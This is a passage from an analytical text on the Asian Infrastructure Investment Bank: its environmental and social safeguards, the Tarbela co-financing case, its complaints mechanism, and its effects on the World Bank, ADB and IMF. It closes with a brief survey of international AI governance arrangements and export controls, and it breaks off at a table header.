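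The AIIB is clearly weaker on disclosure. People living near a planned Category A project get 60 days to read the draft study before the bank decides, half the 120 days they got under the ADB's 2009 policy. An American law has much the same effect as a 120-day rule at the World Bank, because it forbids the US director to vote for a project with significant environmental effects unless the assessment has been public for that long. The law has no force at the AIIB because the United States is not a member. The AIIB's managers can also shorten the 60-day period in exceptional cases, provided they tell the board. The bank does not publish the documents it requires on dam safety.

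The list of exclusions has become stricter. In November 2022 the bank added thermal coal mines, coal-fired power and heating plants, and projects that depend on them. AIIB calls this a "long standing practice" that it had not previously written down. The bank can still finance closing a coal plant early or replacing coal with a cleaner fuel. Gas remains eligible, and people have complained about some projects, including a 1,560-megawatt gas plant in Uzbekistan.

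Some of the AIIB's newer products fall outside the three standards. One is results-based lending, where the bank pays a government as a programme reaches its targets. For these loans, the bank checks the government's own systems instead of applying the standards, and it excludes any Category A activity. It also makes climate policy loans, which support reforms rather than construction, and for these it analyses only the likely effects of the reforms. The World Bank has a similar gap. Its *Environmental and Social Directive/Procedure for Investment Project Financing* (2026) covers only the financing of specific investments, and its policy loans and results-based programmes follow separate rules.

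The AIIB's procurement rules, which govern how borrowers award contracts, are at least as open as those of the older lenders. Like the World Bank, the AIIB lets companies from any country compete, while the ADB generally does not. AIIB borrowers must also write the project's environmental and social requirements into tenders and contracts.

### Whose rules applied at Tarbela

When the AIIB co-finances a project with another lender, its framework lets it use that lender's safeguards instead of its own if it judges them "materially consistent" with its standards. It can also accept the other lender's decision on whether the borrower has complied, and leave complaints to that lender's complaints body.

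An early example is the extension of the Tarbela hydropower dam on the Indus in Pakistan. The World Bank was already paying for a new powerhouse on the dam's fourth tunnel, and the project would add another on the fifth, with a transmission line of about 50 kilometres. *AIIB Watch Cases*, a list kept by the German environmental and human rights group urgewald, puts the planned cost at $823.5 million. The World Bank would lend $390 million, the AIIB $300 million, and Pakistan's government would pay the rest.

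The AIIB classed the project as Category A and approved its loan in September 2016. But the World Bank led, and the AIIB's *Tarbela 5 Hydropower Extension Project* states that the World Bank would supervise the work under its own policies, including those on safeguards and procurement. The AIIB reviewed these policies and concluded that they were compatible with its treaty and consistent with its own rules. Its *Pakistan Tarbela 5 Hydropower Extension* says they were used for the sake of "a harmonized approach".

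Local people had trouble finding out what this meant for them. The Early Warning System's *Pakistan*, a page in a database of development projects, criticized the AIIB for publishing only a short summary. The summary did not identify which World Bank policies the project would trigger.

Anyone with a complaint about the Tarbela project would have had to take it to the World Bank's Inspection Panel, which investigates whether that bank has followed its own policies. The AIIB had no complaints body until March 2019, and the body it has now does not accept complaints about projects like Tarbela. By March 2025, people had filed 45 complaints with partner institutions about ten projects that the AIIB was financing or considering. Tarbela does not seem to have been one of the ten.

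The World Bank had also led the financing of the original Tarbela dam in the 1970s, and many thousands of the families the dam displaced were still poor and seeking compensation, according to Dialogue Earth (2017), an environmental news site. The AIIB promised that the new project would deal with these "social legacy issues" too. World Bank rules set a higher standard than Chinese state lenders usually applied, but Tarbela's history shows that World Bank involvement did not guarantee fair treatment.

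The World Bank remained the senior partner. Profit's *World Bank approves additional $300 million for Tarbela hydropower project* (2026) reports that the World Bank added the money in June 2026, after inflation, extra construction work and interest had raised the project's cost. World Bank money also pays for the project's environmental and social plans, its supervision and its audits. The AIIB added a large, carefully supervised loan to its portfolio with little effort, but in its first year it learned less about enforcing its own rules than it would have by leading the project.

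### Lending on its own

Two-thirds of the bank's first nine projects had an older lender as a partner, but that share fell quickly. Inclusive Development International (2020), a group that helps communities complain about development projects, counted four projects that the AIIB financed without such a partner in 2017, six in 2018 and sixteen in 2019. By then, projects without a partner made up 75 percent of those the bank was considering. More of them were in Category A, and the group urged the bank to hire more specialists to assess and monitor them.

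The bank returned to co-financing during the pandemic, when it made many emergency loans alongside the World Bank and the ADB. More recently, complaints about projects for which the AIIB itself is responsible have become more common. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the total sent to the AIIB's own complaints body rose from 14 to 24, while the total sent to its partners' bodies rose from 45 to 51. This is consistent with the bank again lending more on its own, though publicity about a review of the complaints rules may also have encouraged people to complain.

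The bank tightened its rules once it needed its co-financiers less, which suggests that it hadn't adopted them only to please those partners. A review that began in 2019 produced a longer and more precise framework in 2021, after what AIIB (2021) describes as two rounds of consultation with governments, borrowers and civil society. Inclusive Development International (2020) commented on the draft and welcomed a new section on dam safety, fuller rules on financial intermediaries and a clearer structure.

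It is much harder to tell whether the bank enforces these rules when it lends alone. At the World Bank, much of the public evidence of broken rules comes from Inspection Panel investigations. The AIIB's complaints body has never opened an investigation, so no comparable record exists.

### Why the rules came out so similar

Former World Bank staff did much of the drafting. Natalie Lichtenstein, who had been a lawyer there for three decades, led the legal work on the AIIB's treaty, and Stephen Lintner, a former World Bank safeguards specialist, worked on the first framework. The drafters' experience with the World Bank's old rules is the best explanation of why the first framework looked so much like them. The complaints policy also drew on the policies of seven other institutions, including the World Bank and the ADB, according to *CEIU Report on the AIIB Project-affected People's Mechanism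 (PPM) Policy Review* (Toor, 2025). When the AIIB reviewed its complaints policy, it hired consultants from the World Bank and its Inspection Panel.

But somebody had to choose those drafters and accept what they wrote. The Europeans had pressed for rules like the World Bank's, and with Australia's help they could have blocked a weak policy. They had the most leverage at the start, because the treaty requires the bank's operations to comply with policies on environmental and social effects, and the bank could hardly have begun lending without an agreed framework.

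Since then, the three-quarters majority required for major policies has protected the existing text. If Western members block a weaker revision, that text stays in force, but China can block a stronger one. The influence of Western shareholders therefore explains the quality of the first framework better than it explains any later improvement.

Co-financing gave the bank a practical reason to keep its standards similar to its partners'. Its rules allow it to adopt another lender's safeguards only if they are materially consistent with its own, which would be harder to certify the more the two sets differed. A lender asked to work under the AIIB's rules would want to make a similar check. Similar standards also help borrowers, because a ministry that deals with three banks would otherwise have to write three kinds of study for one road. The AIIB's framework lets a borrower that has adopted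 another development bank's safeguards keep using them. Toor also cites the burden on borrowers as a reason to rely on partners' complaints bodies, and adds that doing so avoids contradictory findings.

The need for a top credit rating is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The rating matters to the bank, because paying a quarter of a percentage point more interest on its debt at the end of 2025 would cost it about $98 million a year. But Moody's, Fitch and S&P all gave the bank their highest rating in mid-2017, when it had made few loans and had almost no record of applying its safeguards. They relied mainly on its capital and the strength of its shareholders. A scandal over a dam or a mass eviction might still worry some investors, and one stated purpose of the framework is to manage risks to the bank's reputation. The bank therefore has a reason to have respectable safeguards,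 but they need not be as demanding as the World Bank's.

The wish for international standing in Zheng's proposal also fits the facts, because a bank notorious for evictions would have damaged China's reputation. China's state lenders financed coal plants abroad for years, until Xi promised in September 2021 that China would build no new ones there. If the AIIB has long excluded coal, as it says, it was probably stricter than those lenders before the promise. China seems to have been willing to accept rules for the AIIB that it did not impose on its own banks. But European shareholders wanted such rules too, so the coal exclusion does not show whose wishes counted for more.

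None of these forces is enough on its own, and their strength varies from rule to rule. They mostly encourage the bank to adopt good rules and publish them, but they give its managers little reason to welcome investigations into whether they followed those rules.

### Discretion and distance

After the 2021 revision, urgewald (2021) counted the phrase "if/as appropriate" 120 times in the framework, words such as "if feasible" or "deferral" more than 60 times, and "mandatory" only five times. It also complained that the text never described any commitment as legally binding, although the bank's managers had told urgewald that the borrower's management plan should contain such commitments.

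The word count shows that the bank has a lot of discretion, but it would be more informative alongside a count for the World Bank's framework, which also leaves much to judgment. Rules that cover both a rural road and a large dam need some flexibility. The bank has a fairly good answer to the complaint about binding force. A policy does not bind a borrower by itself, but the current framework requires the loan agreement to include every measure the borrower has to take. If the borrower breaks its promises, the bank has contractual remedies, though the public still depends on the bank to use them.

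The bank's most consequential discretion is that, in "exceptional circumstances", it can approve a loan before the environmental and social studies are complete. NGO Forum on ADB objected to this phased approach in 2015, but the framework still allows it. Except in emergencies, the borrower must complete the study for an activity, and the bank must approve the plans for managing its effects, before the activity begins. But by then the directors have already voted on the loan, and the affected people have lost their best chance to influence the decision.

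Loans through financial intermediaries put more distance between the AIIB and the people affected. The AIIB gives money to a local bank or an investment fund, which then chooses the projects. Inclusive Development International counted nine such deals under the AIIB's own safeguards by early 2020. The intermediary must exclude everything on the AIIB's exclusion list, and at first every higher-risk investment needs the AIIB's approval. Once the intermediary has shown that it can assess risks well, the AIIB may require approval for only some of these investments, but these must include everything in Category A. The system could work, but it depends heavily on the intermediary's honesty and competence.

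The AIIB also buys publicly traded securities, and its usual safeguards do not apply to them. The bank says that an investor in these securities has to rely on public information and cannot negotiate special conditions with the company. Its directors therefore approve a separate set of environmental, social and governance criteria for each of these operations. People harmed by a company in the portfolio cannot use the AIIB's complaints body.

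### The complaints that nobody heard

The bank's complaints body, the Project-affected People's Mechanism, began work in March 2019. It can answer simple questions while the bank is preparing a project, mediate in disputes, and investigate whether the bank has broken its own environmental and social policy. *A legal study of the AIIB's new Environmental and Social Framework* (2022) called combining these three functions in one body a major innovation. It said that requiring people to complain first at project level appeared to reduce their protection, but would probably work much like the World Bank's rules in practice.

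Toor, who runs the mechanism's secretariat, reports that the AIIB's partners had accepted 22 of the 45 complaints they had received by March 2025, while the AIIB's own body had accepted none of its 14. At the partners' rate, it would have accepted about seven. The numbers are small, and some complaints had clearly been sent to the wrong body, but the difference is too large to be chance alone.

| Main reason for rejecting the complaint | Number |
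| --- | --- |
| Only one person had signed it | 6 |
| A partner's complaints body was responsible | 3 |
| The complainants had not tried the project's complaints desk and the bank's management first | 2 |
| It was anonymous | 1 |
| It concerned procurement, which the mechanism does not cover | 1 |
| The bank had dropped the project | 1 |

The requirement to try other channels first blocked eight of the fourteen complaints. Toor's case list shows that these included all six filed by one person, so abolishing the two-person rule would not have made any of them eligible, even though the table makes that rule look like the main obstacle. The World Bank and the ADB also ask for two complainants. urgewald's *A statement on the newly updated Project-Affected People's Mechanism Policy* (2026) argues that the AIIB is instead unusual in making people go through both the borrower and the bank's management,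 which no other multilateral development bank does.

Four of the rejected complaints, all from early 2025, concerned a ring road around Chennai in India. They were about low or late payment for land, lost electricity connections and dust. The mechanism rejected each one because it came from a single person. It sent the complainants to the bank's project team, and one later said the team had partly resolved the problem.

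The bank defends this approach by arguing that the people closest to a project can usually fix a problem fastest. In AIIB (2026), Toor describes the mechanism as a last resort and says it will guide people who have not yet tried the other channels. A case in Bangladesh gives the bank's argument some support. After the mechanism referred complaints about a bridge's design to the project team, one group of complainants confirmed that their problems had been solved, probably sooner than a legalistic investigation would have allowed.

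The defence is weaker for people who fear the borrower. Toor's own report acknowledges that project-level complaints desks are sometimes missing, hard to reach or biased. It also acknowledges that most complainants asked for confidentiality, citing possible retaliation. Telling them to complain first to the agency that is taking their land is unlikely to help.

Campaigners had made these points for years. In *Roadblocks to Accountability*, which Counterview (2023) summarises, three groups found that the bank lagged behind its peers on nine indicators. The record embarrassed some of the bank's directors, according to Sharing4Good's *AIIB new accountability mechanism policy launches* (2026). The bank started a review in late 2023 and hired a former member of the World Bank's Inspection Panel to assess the mechanism independently.

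The reviewer recommended sweeping changes, according to urgewald's *AIIB Misses Its Chance to Be Accountable to Local Communities*. In September 2024 the directors told the unit in charge to work with management on a proposal the board could agree on. This gave managers a large say in the rules of the mechanism that is supposed to check their compliance. The unit judged the existing policy fundamentally sound and proposed much smaller changes. AIIB (2025) announced that the directors had approved the revision unanimously on 18 December.

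The new policy has been in force since 1 January 2026. One person can now complain alone, but only about sexual exploitation, abuse or harassment, or other gender-based violence. A court case no longer rules out an investigation. People need to wait only 45 days for the bank's managers to respond, though urgewald notes that no such limit applies to the borrower. If a partner's complaints body finds that a co-financed project broke the rules, the AIIB's managers must explain to the directors what the bank should learn from it.

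In Devex's *AIIB updates grievance rules, winning cautious civil society optimism*, Hwee Tin Kng, the unit's acting head, said the revision showed the bank's belief in accountability. The changes should help some people, but the four complainants in Chennai would probably still fail, because each complained alone, about land, electricity or dust. Urgewald reasonably proposes judging the new rules by whether the mechanism accepts any case at all, and whether the people who brought it then get a fair process.

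### Did the older lenders move too?

The older lenders could become more like the AIIB by relying more on borrowers' own laws and agencies. The AIIB's framework allows this for all or part of a project if the borrower's system can achieve results materially consistent with the bank's standards. Borrowing governments like this because it saves paperwork and respects their authority. Campaigners tend to dislike it because a law that looks good may be badly enforced.

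The older lenders were already using borrowers' systems before the AIIB existed. The World Bank began testing the practice in 2005, and the Asia Society's *Asian Development Bank (ADB) Safeguard Policy Statement (SPS)* describes similar provisions in the ADB's 2009 policy. The World Bank began the review that led to its current framework in 2012, a year before Xi proposed the AIIB. Much of the resemblance on this point therefore comes from the AIIB adopting an existing idea.

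The ADB's latest revision of its standards is a better place to look for the AIIB's influence on older lenders, because the AIIB was lending in the same countries at the time. Borrowing governments asked for more flexibility and efficiency, while civil society groups feared weaker standards, according to a presentation by ADB (2026). The ADB's *Environmental and Social Framework* (2024) lists closer alignment with other development banks among its main aims, and presents this as a way to cut borrowers' costs and strengthen their own systems. It also promises borrowers more support in using those systems.

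On most other points, however, the ADB moved towards the World Bank. It replaced its three safeguard areas with ten standards, which cover labour, climate and discrimination more broadly, and its old categories with the World Bank's four risk levels. Projects whose initial outline the ADB approved before the changeover stay under the 2009 policy, so the two systems will overlap for years. Once the overlap ends, the AIIB will be the only one of the three that still sorts projects into Categories A, B and C and asks indigenous communities for broad support instead of consent.

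## Did the new bank change the older institutions?

Several changes at the older institutions after 2013 suited China. The World Bank and the ADB put more emphasis on infrastructure, and the World Bank gave borrowing governments more freedom to follow their own rules. China's share of the World Bank's votes also rose. Its share at the IMF rose once, when the 2010 reform took effect, and has hardly changed since. But some of these changes were under way before Xi proposed the AIIB, and the new bank probably reinforced more of them than it started.

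### Why a rival might force reform

In *Renegotiating the World Order*, the political scientist Phillip Lipscy compares international institutions to firms in a market. A firm with many competitors must please its customers or lose them. Likewise, a dissatisfied member can credibly threaten to leave an institution if it has another good way to get what it wants. Lipscy expects institutions whose members have such alternatives to adjust quickly or become irrelevant. An institution without competitors can resist change for decades, even when many members are unhappy.

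On this theory, development banks should change more readily than the IMF. Governments, private donors and other development banks can pay for a road or a clinic. Lending in a financial crisis is harder to copy, because the lender has to monitor economies worldwide and raise large sums at short notice. It must also impose unpopular conditions, which is politically easier for a body that represents nearly every country.

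Lipscy compares the IMF with the World Bank because the two are otherwise similar. In the early 1980s Japan demanded votes to match its economy, more Japanese staff and recognition for its own ideas about development. It threatened to withhold money otherwise, and it succeeded much sooner at the World Bank than at the IMF. Lipscy tests the theory on the same two institutions in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015). He does not claim that threats always work quickly. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, hoping to speed up reform, but he dates serious reform there to 1999, about 15 years later.

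The theory suggests that the AIIB should have affected the World Bank and the ADB more than the IMF, but that the effect might be small because development lending was already competitive. Governments had founded about two dozen development banks since 1944, and China's state lenders were financing projects abroad on a large scale. One more lender would not have changed most borrowers' choices very much.

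*Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) distinguishes two ways of using one institution to challenge another. In regime shifting, dissatisfied states take an issue to an existing body whose rules suit them better. For example, European countries wanted to restrict imports of genetically modified crops, but the World Trade Organization demanded scientific proof of harm, so they negotiated more cautious rules under a UN treaty on biodiversity. In competitive regime creation, dissatisfied states create a new body, as China did with the AIIB.

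Founding a bank might also persuade other governments where complaints had failed. Faude and Parizek (2020), in *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, argue that established powers can't easily tell how determined a challenger is, because complaining is easy. A new bank costs money and can fail in public, so it is better evidence of determination. Once the established powers take the challenger seriously, the two sides can start making concessions.

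Faude and Parizek think China was sending such a signal about its votes at the World Bank. They argue that if China had mainly wanted more infrastructure in Asia, it could have given the ADB more capital at less cost and risk. But China could not enlarge the ADB alone, and according to Morris the United States had opposed further capital increases at the development banks, so that option may not have been available. Faude and Parizek acknowledge that the signal was weaker because the AIIB's rules were so similar to the World Bank's.

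### A decade without movement at the IMF

In March 2015 Lew used the AIIB as an argument for the IMF reform, and Congress approved the reform nine months later. Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary, had warned that people might remember the allies' decision to join as the moment America lost its role as underwriter of the world economy. The AIIB may well have helped supporters of the reform, because they could point to it as a consequence of delay.

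The AIIB may have helped persuade Congress to approve the IMF reforms agreed in 2010, but there is little evidence that it changed the older institutions beyond that. Congress approved the 2010 package and gave China nothing extra. The reforms passed as a small part of a large budget deal, so it is hard to know why their opponents gave way.

The quota reviews since then have not raised China's share. The fifteenth ended in early 2020 without any increase in quotas. In December 2023 the governors approved the sixteenth, which will raise every member's quota by 50 percent, or about SDR 238 billion in total, leaving each member's share unchanged.

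Even this increase has been awaiting approval from Congress. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, was still arguing for it in April 2026, according to *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos, mas também precisam da vigilância* (2026). Brazil wants the seventeenth review to redistribute votes, but that review cannot go ahead until members have settled the sixteenth. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the same month that his government remained committed to a "strong, quota-based" IMF, according to Fitzgerald's *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans* (2026).

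The 2010 reform gave China 6.07 percent of the votes at the IMF. In September 2026 it had 6.08 percent, just behind Japan's 6.14, according to HK01's *世行行長美國定、IMF總裁歐洲定 布雷頓森林體系裡中國拿到什麼* (2026), a republished WeChat article. The article puts China's share of world GDP in 2025 at about 16.9 percent. China's voting share is about 36 percent of its GDP share, up from 30 percent in 2013. Nearly all of that increase came from the 2010 reform, which members agreed to three years before Xi proposed the AIIB.

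China has done better with senior posts. One of the IMF's deputy managing directors has come from China since 2011, and Georgieva has proposed Liao Min, a Chinese vice minister of finance, as the next. But this custom also predates the AIIB, and a deputy managing director has no vote on the board.

The standstill fits Lipscy's theory. A country that runs out of dollars can't replace the IMF with an infrastructure bank, and most of the money in the BRICS reserve arrangement is available only to countries with an IMF programme. But the voting rules could also explain the standstill. The United States can block a change in IMF quotas by itself, but not an increase in the World Bank's capital, which needs only 75 percent of the votes. So China might have gained more at the World Bank even if both institutions had faced the same competition.

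### What changed at the World Bank and the ADB

Wang and Sampson (2022), in *China's Multi-Front Institutional Strategies in International Development Finance*, studied what China complained about at the two development banks and what it obtained. They read Chinese representatives' speeches from the 1990s to 2021 and interviewed current and former bank employees. They conclude that China had considerable success changing lending policy but much less changing who held power.

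The dates rule out some of the larger claims about the AIIB's influence, because several of the changes had begun before it existed.

| Change | Earlier steps | Agreed or in force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan's infrastructure fund | Existing Japanese and ADB lending | Announced May 2015 |
| More votes for developing countries at the World Bank | Agreed in 2010 | In force by 2016 |
| More use of borrowers' own rules at the World Bank | Trials from 2005, review from 2012 | Approved 2016, in force 2018 |
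| Larger ADB balance sheet | Under study from 2013 | In force 2017 |
| World Bank capital increase | Review of shareholdings promised in 2010 | Agreed 2018 |

The most direct evidence of competition comes from the World Bank's consultation on its new safeguards. South African representatives warned that extra requirements would make the World Bank uncompetitive with the AIIB and the New Development Bank. The final rules gave large borrowers more freedom to use their own systems, as China had wanted. About ten years earlier, World Bank staff had judged a similar proposal for China premature.

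But China had also been applying pressure from inside. In the mid-2000s, with support from other borrowers, it threatened to stop borrowing unless the World Bank changed its anti-corruption investigations. The AIIB gave borrowers another argument in a dispute that was already well under way.

The older banks also gave infrastructure higher priority. At the ADB's annual meeting in May 2016, Japan and the United States urged the bank to remain focused on infrastructure. Infrastructure had been one of five core areas in the ADB's 2008 strategy and became a key priority in its 2018 strategy. In a joint declaration in 2016, the ADB set a goal of devoting 70 percent of its lending to infrastructure over five years, and the World Bank set a goal of 35 to 50 percent.

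Wang and Sampson link these efforts to the AIIB and to China's own lending abroad. That is plausible, but the ADB was already spending more than half its budget on infrastructure, and targets don't show how much extra it built. China also worked with the older lenders on infrastructure, and was the second-largest government donor, after Japan, to the World Bank's Global Infrastructure Facility. Changes at the World Bank could therefore have come from China's cooperation as well as its competition.

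Comparing countries would give better evidence than a series of announcements. Zeitz, whose work Qian and colleagues discuss, found that the World Bank offered more infrastructure-heavy projects to countries that received more Chinese aid. This suggests that the World Bank responds to competition, although the competitor in that study was China's own aid programme, not the AIIB.

### More capital and a few more votes

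The World Bank's capital increase of April 2018 is closer to what Lipscy's theory predicts. Members agreed to pay in $13 billion, with $7.5 billion for the bank's main lending arm and the rest for its private-sector arm. In 2015 Morris had blamed the AIIB's founding on American reluctance to enlarge the older banks, but the Trump administration agreed to the 2018 increase.

In return, it obtained higher charges for better-off borrowers and a shift of lending towards poorer countries. These changes left China worse off as a borrower, although it gained as a shareholder.

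The increase also gave China more votes. Wang and Sampson put its share at 5.33 percent in 2016, when the changes agreed in 2010 were in force. But Faude and Parizek, writing in 2020, still put it at 4.45 percent. Most of the later rise must therefore have come from shares members bought after the 2018 agreement.

Wang and Sampson think the AIIB quite possibly prompted the World Bank to implement the 2010 changes. The AIIB could hardly have affected the terms, which members had settled years earlier. It may have had more influence in 2018, because by then China had shown that it could put its money elsewhere. But even without the AIIB, the World Bank would have needed capital, China would have been willing to provide some, and members would already have promised to review their shareholdings.

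By October 2026 China held about 6 percent of the World Bank, less than half of what the bank's own formula suggested, according to a Reuters report on a Center for Global Development study (*China's funding of development institutions up sharply*, The Business Times). American and other Western officials were resisting a larger change, arguing that members had not reached a consensus and that China was not transparent enough.

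The ADB is the hardest case for the theory. It is the AIIB's closest counterpart and faces the most direct competition, yet even in 2022 Wang and Sampson saw little prospect of a large increase in China's small share of ADB votes. One possible reason is that China needed those votes less once it had its own bank. An outside option can strengthen a member's threat to leave, but it can also make reform less important to that member.

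Wang and Sampson offer a different explanation for China's uneven success. They argue that outside pressure works best after a country has already pushed hard for change from inside. China had done this over safeguards and infrastructure, but much less over votes. But votes also differ from lending policy because one member's voting share can rise only if another's falls, while a bank can finance more roads without making any member worse off. With so few cases, we can't separate the effect of China's tactics from the difficulty of the demand.

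The ADB did become larger in January 2017, when it merged its fund for cheap loans to poorer countries with its main balance sheet. This roughly tripled the capital supporting its ordinary lending and let it lend up to about 50% more without asking shareholders for more money. The ADB had been studying the merger since 2013, when nobody knew whether the AIIB would attract many members. Competition may have made shareholders quicker to approve the merger, but it was a sensible use of existing money anyway.

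Japan responded more visibly. In May 2015, two months after the Europeans applied to join the AIIB, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe promised $110 billion for "quality infrastructure" in Asia over five years. The amount was slightly larger than the AIIB's planned capital, and the emphasis on quality invited a comparison with Chinese projects. But nearly half the money was to come from the ADB, and the total was only about 30 percent more than Japan and the ADB had provided over the previous five years. The AIIB probably influenced the timing and presentation of the promise more than the amount of lending.

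### Did founders borrow less from the World Bank?

The best statistical evidence is about borrowing countries. In *The Impact of China's AIIB on the World Bank* (2023), Qian, Vreeland and Zhao examined whether developing countries that founded the AIIB then took on fewer World Bank infrastructure projects. Their data covered 155 countries that borrowed from the World Bank between 1992 and 2019, including 31 AIIB founders.

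They counted the new infrastructure projects that the World Bank approved for each country each year. A project was classed as infrastructure if at least half its cost was in agriculture, energy and mining, communications, transport, or water and waste. Narrower definitions gave similar results.

Founders and other borrowers were already on different trends before 2016, so comparing them directly would have been misleading. The study instead used a model to estimate how many projects the founders would have had if they had not founded the AIIB. The model was based on each country's past and on patterns shared across countries. The difference between that estimate and the actual number is the estimated effect of being a founder.

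Each founder took on an average of 2.28 new projects a year between 2016 and 2019. According to the model, they would otherwise have taken on about 2.94 each. The estimated fall is 0.66 projects a year per founder, or about 22 percent, which amounts to about 20 fewer projects a year across all 31 founders.

The paper also tests other explanations. A check that treated 2014 as the AIIB's opening year found almost no effect before 2016. Countries that joined later showed no decline, and neither did the founders' World Bank projects outside infrastructure. These results make a general quarrel between the founders and the World Bank a less likely explanation.

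They also looked for signs that Washington was punishing founders. The World Bank did not attach tougher conditions to founders' loans, and American votes on their projects gave weak and mixed evidence. Qian and colleagues reported in 2024 that American support for friendly founders had dropped, which weakens this finding somewhat, but American votes rarely stop a project. A World Bank specialist told the authors that closer ties with China were leading one founder to take fewer projects, and that the World Bank "did try to win back more projects".

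The reason the founders took on fewer World Bank projects is less clear. They had not simply replaced them with AIIB projects, because the decline also appeared among founders that had not yet borrowed from the AIIB, and it remained when each country's AIIB projects were added to its World Bank total. The paper suggests that some governments were waiting for easier loans from Beijing, or showing the World Bank that they wanted reform.

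The AIIB promised to be quicker than the older development banks. By one calculation, its projects took an average of seven months from concept to approval, while the World Bank took more than two years from concept to first payment. The real gap was smaller than these figures suggest, because the World Bank figure also includes the wait between approval and first payment, which can be long.

Another possibility is that founding members were borrowing from China's state lenders. The Belt and Road Initiative was expanding in the same years, and many of the AIIB's founding members lay along its routes. The study controlled for income, population, debt payments, aid, foreign investment, domestic politics and voting at the United Nations, but not for Chinese loans. Its model may capture some of their influence indirectly. If it doesn't, the study may have measured the effect of closer relations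 with China in general, with AIIB membership as one sign of them.

The decline may also have been brief. It was largest in 2017 and smaller in 2018, and by 2019 it could no longer be statistically distinguished from no effect. The study excludes 2020 because the pandemic had changed lending everywhere. Its estimates also suggest that founders borrowed less money, but they are precise enough to establish a fall only in 2018. The study is good evidence that founders started fewer World Bank infrastructure projects for a few years, but not that they stopped borrowing from the World Bank.

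### The AIIB beside its rivals

The AIIB had 111 approved members by September 2026 and had approved more than $79 billion for over 400 projects in 43 economies, according to Xinhua's *AIIB annual meeting eyes greater development impact, innovation* (2026). That is a large membership for a bank that opened ten years earlier, but its lending is still modest.

In 2024 the AIIB approved about $8 billion in financing. That was about a third of what the ADB committed from its own resources that year (about $24 billion) and an eighth of what the World Bank's two arms that lend to governments committed in the financial year ending that June (about $69 billion). Everything the AIIB had approved by September 2026 came to only slightly more than that $69 billion. The gap is narrower in Asian infrastructure, because the World Bank lends worldwide and also funds schools, health and much else.

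The AIIB has been growing quickly. It had approved $59 billion by 6 February 2025 (American University, 2025), and the total then rose by about $20 billion in under 20 months. That is roughly $12 billion a year, compared with an average of $6.5 billion over its first nine years. Zou Jiayi, the bank's president, told Ren and Zhou that she wants annual approvals to reach about $20 billion by 2030 (*AIIB to boost infrastructure connectivity via scaled-up financing*, 2026).

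That would bring the AIIB close to the ADB's lending in 2024. But the ADB is growing too. In 2023 it changed its rules on how much capital it must hold against its loans, which raised its annual lending capacity to more than $36 billion. If both banks carry out their plans, the AIIB will still be smaller in 2030.

### Has Washington made the bank more important?

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of American membership in international organisations. That month, American University published an argument that the AIIB could step in if the United States retreated from the World Bank. So far Washington has stayed in the World Bank and tried to redirect it. In April 2026 Bessent welcomed the coming end of the bank's climate action plan and called for "high-quality, durable projects" instead of lending targets. He also wanted the bank to finance critical minerals, so that other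 countries would depend less on Chinese supplies.

Some of this is close to what China had asked for. Chinese officials had complained for years that the World Bank spent too little on infrastructure and too much on changing how borrowers governed themselves. If the World Bank financed more mines, railways and ports, it would address part of that complaint, even though Washington's purpose was to weaken China's hold on mineral supplies.

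The AIIB has a clearer opportunity in climate finance. Zou lists renewable energy and climate resilience among the bank's priorities, and she says members want more help moving to low-carbon energy. If the World Bank turns away such projects because of American pressure, the AIIB is an obvious alternative. The AIIB's recent growth does not show that this is already happening. Fitzgerald reports that war with Iran disrupted oil supplies in 2026, and the AIIB opened a new facility that year for energy, food security and economic resilience, which has supported Bangladesh and Fiji. Borrowers may have wanted more emergency money regardless of Washington's climate policy.

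China has also kept supporting the older lenders. The Business Times reports that its funding for development banks reached $3 billion in 2024, and that it had become the fifth-largest donor to the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. China's own borrowing from development banks fell from $8 billion in 2021 to $4.7 billion in 2024, and the World Bank has announced it will stop lending to China after 2031. As China borrows less, it has less to lose from confronting the World Bank, but it can no longer threaten to stop borrowing, as it did in the mid-2000s.

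The AIIB, which the United States once asked its allies not to join, has helped the World Bank lend more. Under a 2023 agreement, it guaranteed up to $1 billion of the World Bank's loans to governments. The guarantee reduced the World Bank's risk, which left it room for new loans, and gave the AIIB exposure to a wider range of borrowers. If the United States limits the World Bank's capital in future, the World Bank may need more of these guarantees.

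## What have states outside the leading AI arrangements built so far?

When China complained about its votes at the IMF, anyone could look up how many it had. AI has no equivalent of the IMF, so a government that feels left out must first work out which arrangements it doesn't belong to. An AI club would be a limited group of states that sets the rules for advanced AI or controls access to it. Several arrangements do some of this, but none does all of it.

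The main institution that states outside the leading AI arrangements have built is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a China-led treaty body based in Shanghai. It had 38 members by August 2026, but in November China was still talking about starting its operations.

### Who writes the rules and who controls the technology

The oldest candidates for an AI club are groups that write rules. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019. China is not a member, but it belongs to the G20, which within weeks endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, through the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD principles and the G7 code are voluntary. The Global Partnership on AI, now part of the OECD's work, has a broader membership that includes India, Brazil,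 Senegal and Serbia.

Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, formed an international network in 2024. Its first members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members compare testing methods, but the network cannot license models or deny anyone access to them.

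Pax Silica is closer to an ordinary club. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, from raw materials to finished chips, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. Around two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, Australia and South Korea. India joined in February 2026 and Kazakhstan on 25 June. The framework is not binding. Its members cooperate on investment, supply chains and export controls, and can take part in shared investments, according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*. A larger group of 35 countries and regions signed a looser statement on AI cooperation with Washington the same month.

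The United States also restricts the technology directly. Since 2022 it has increasingly limited China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. On 12 June 2026 it applied export controls to finished AI models for the first time, covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two new models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic said it had to restrict access for foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. It could not immediately check users' nationality, so it suspended access more widely. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide. Mythos 5, which Anthropic designed for advanced cybersecurity work, stayed limited to approved organisations.

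| Arrangement | Who is in it | What it does | What outsiders lack |
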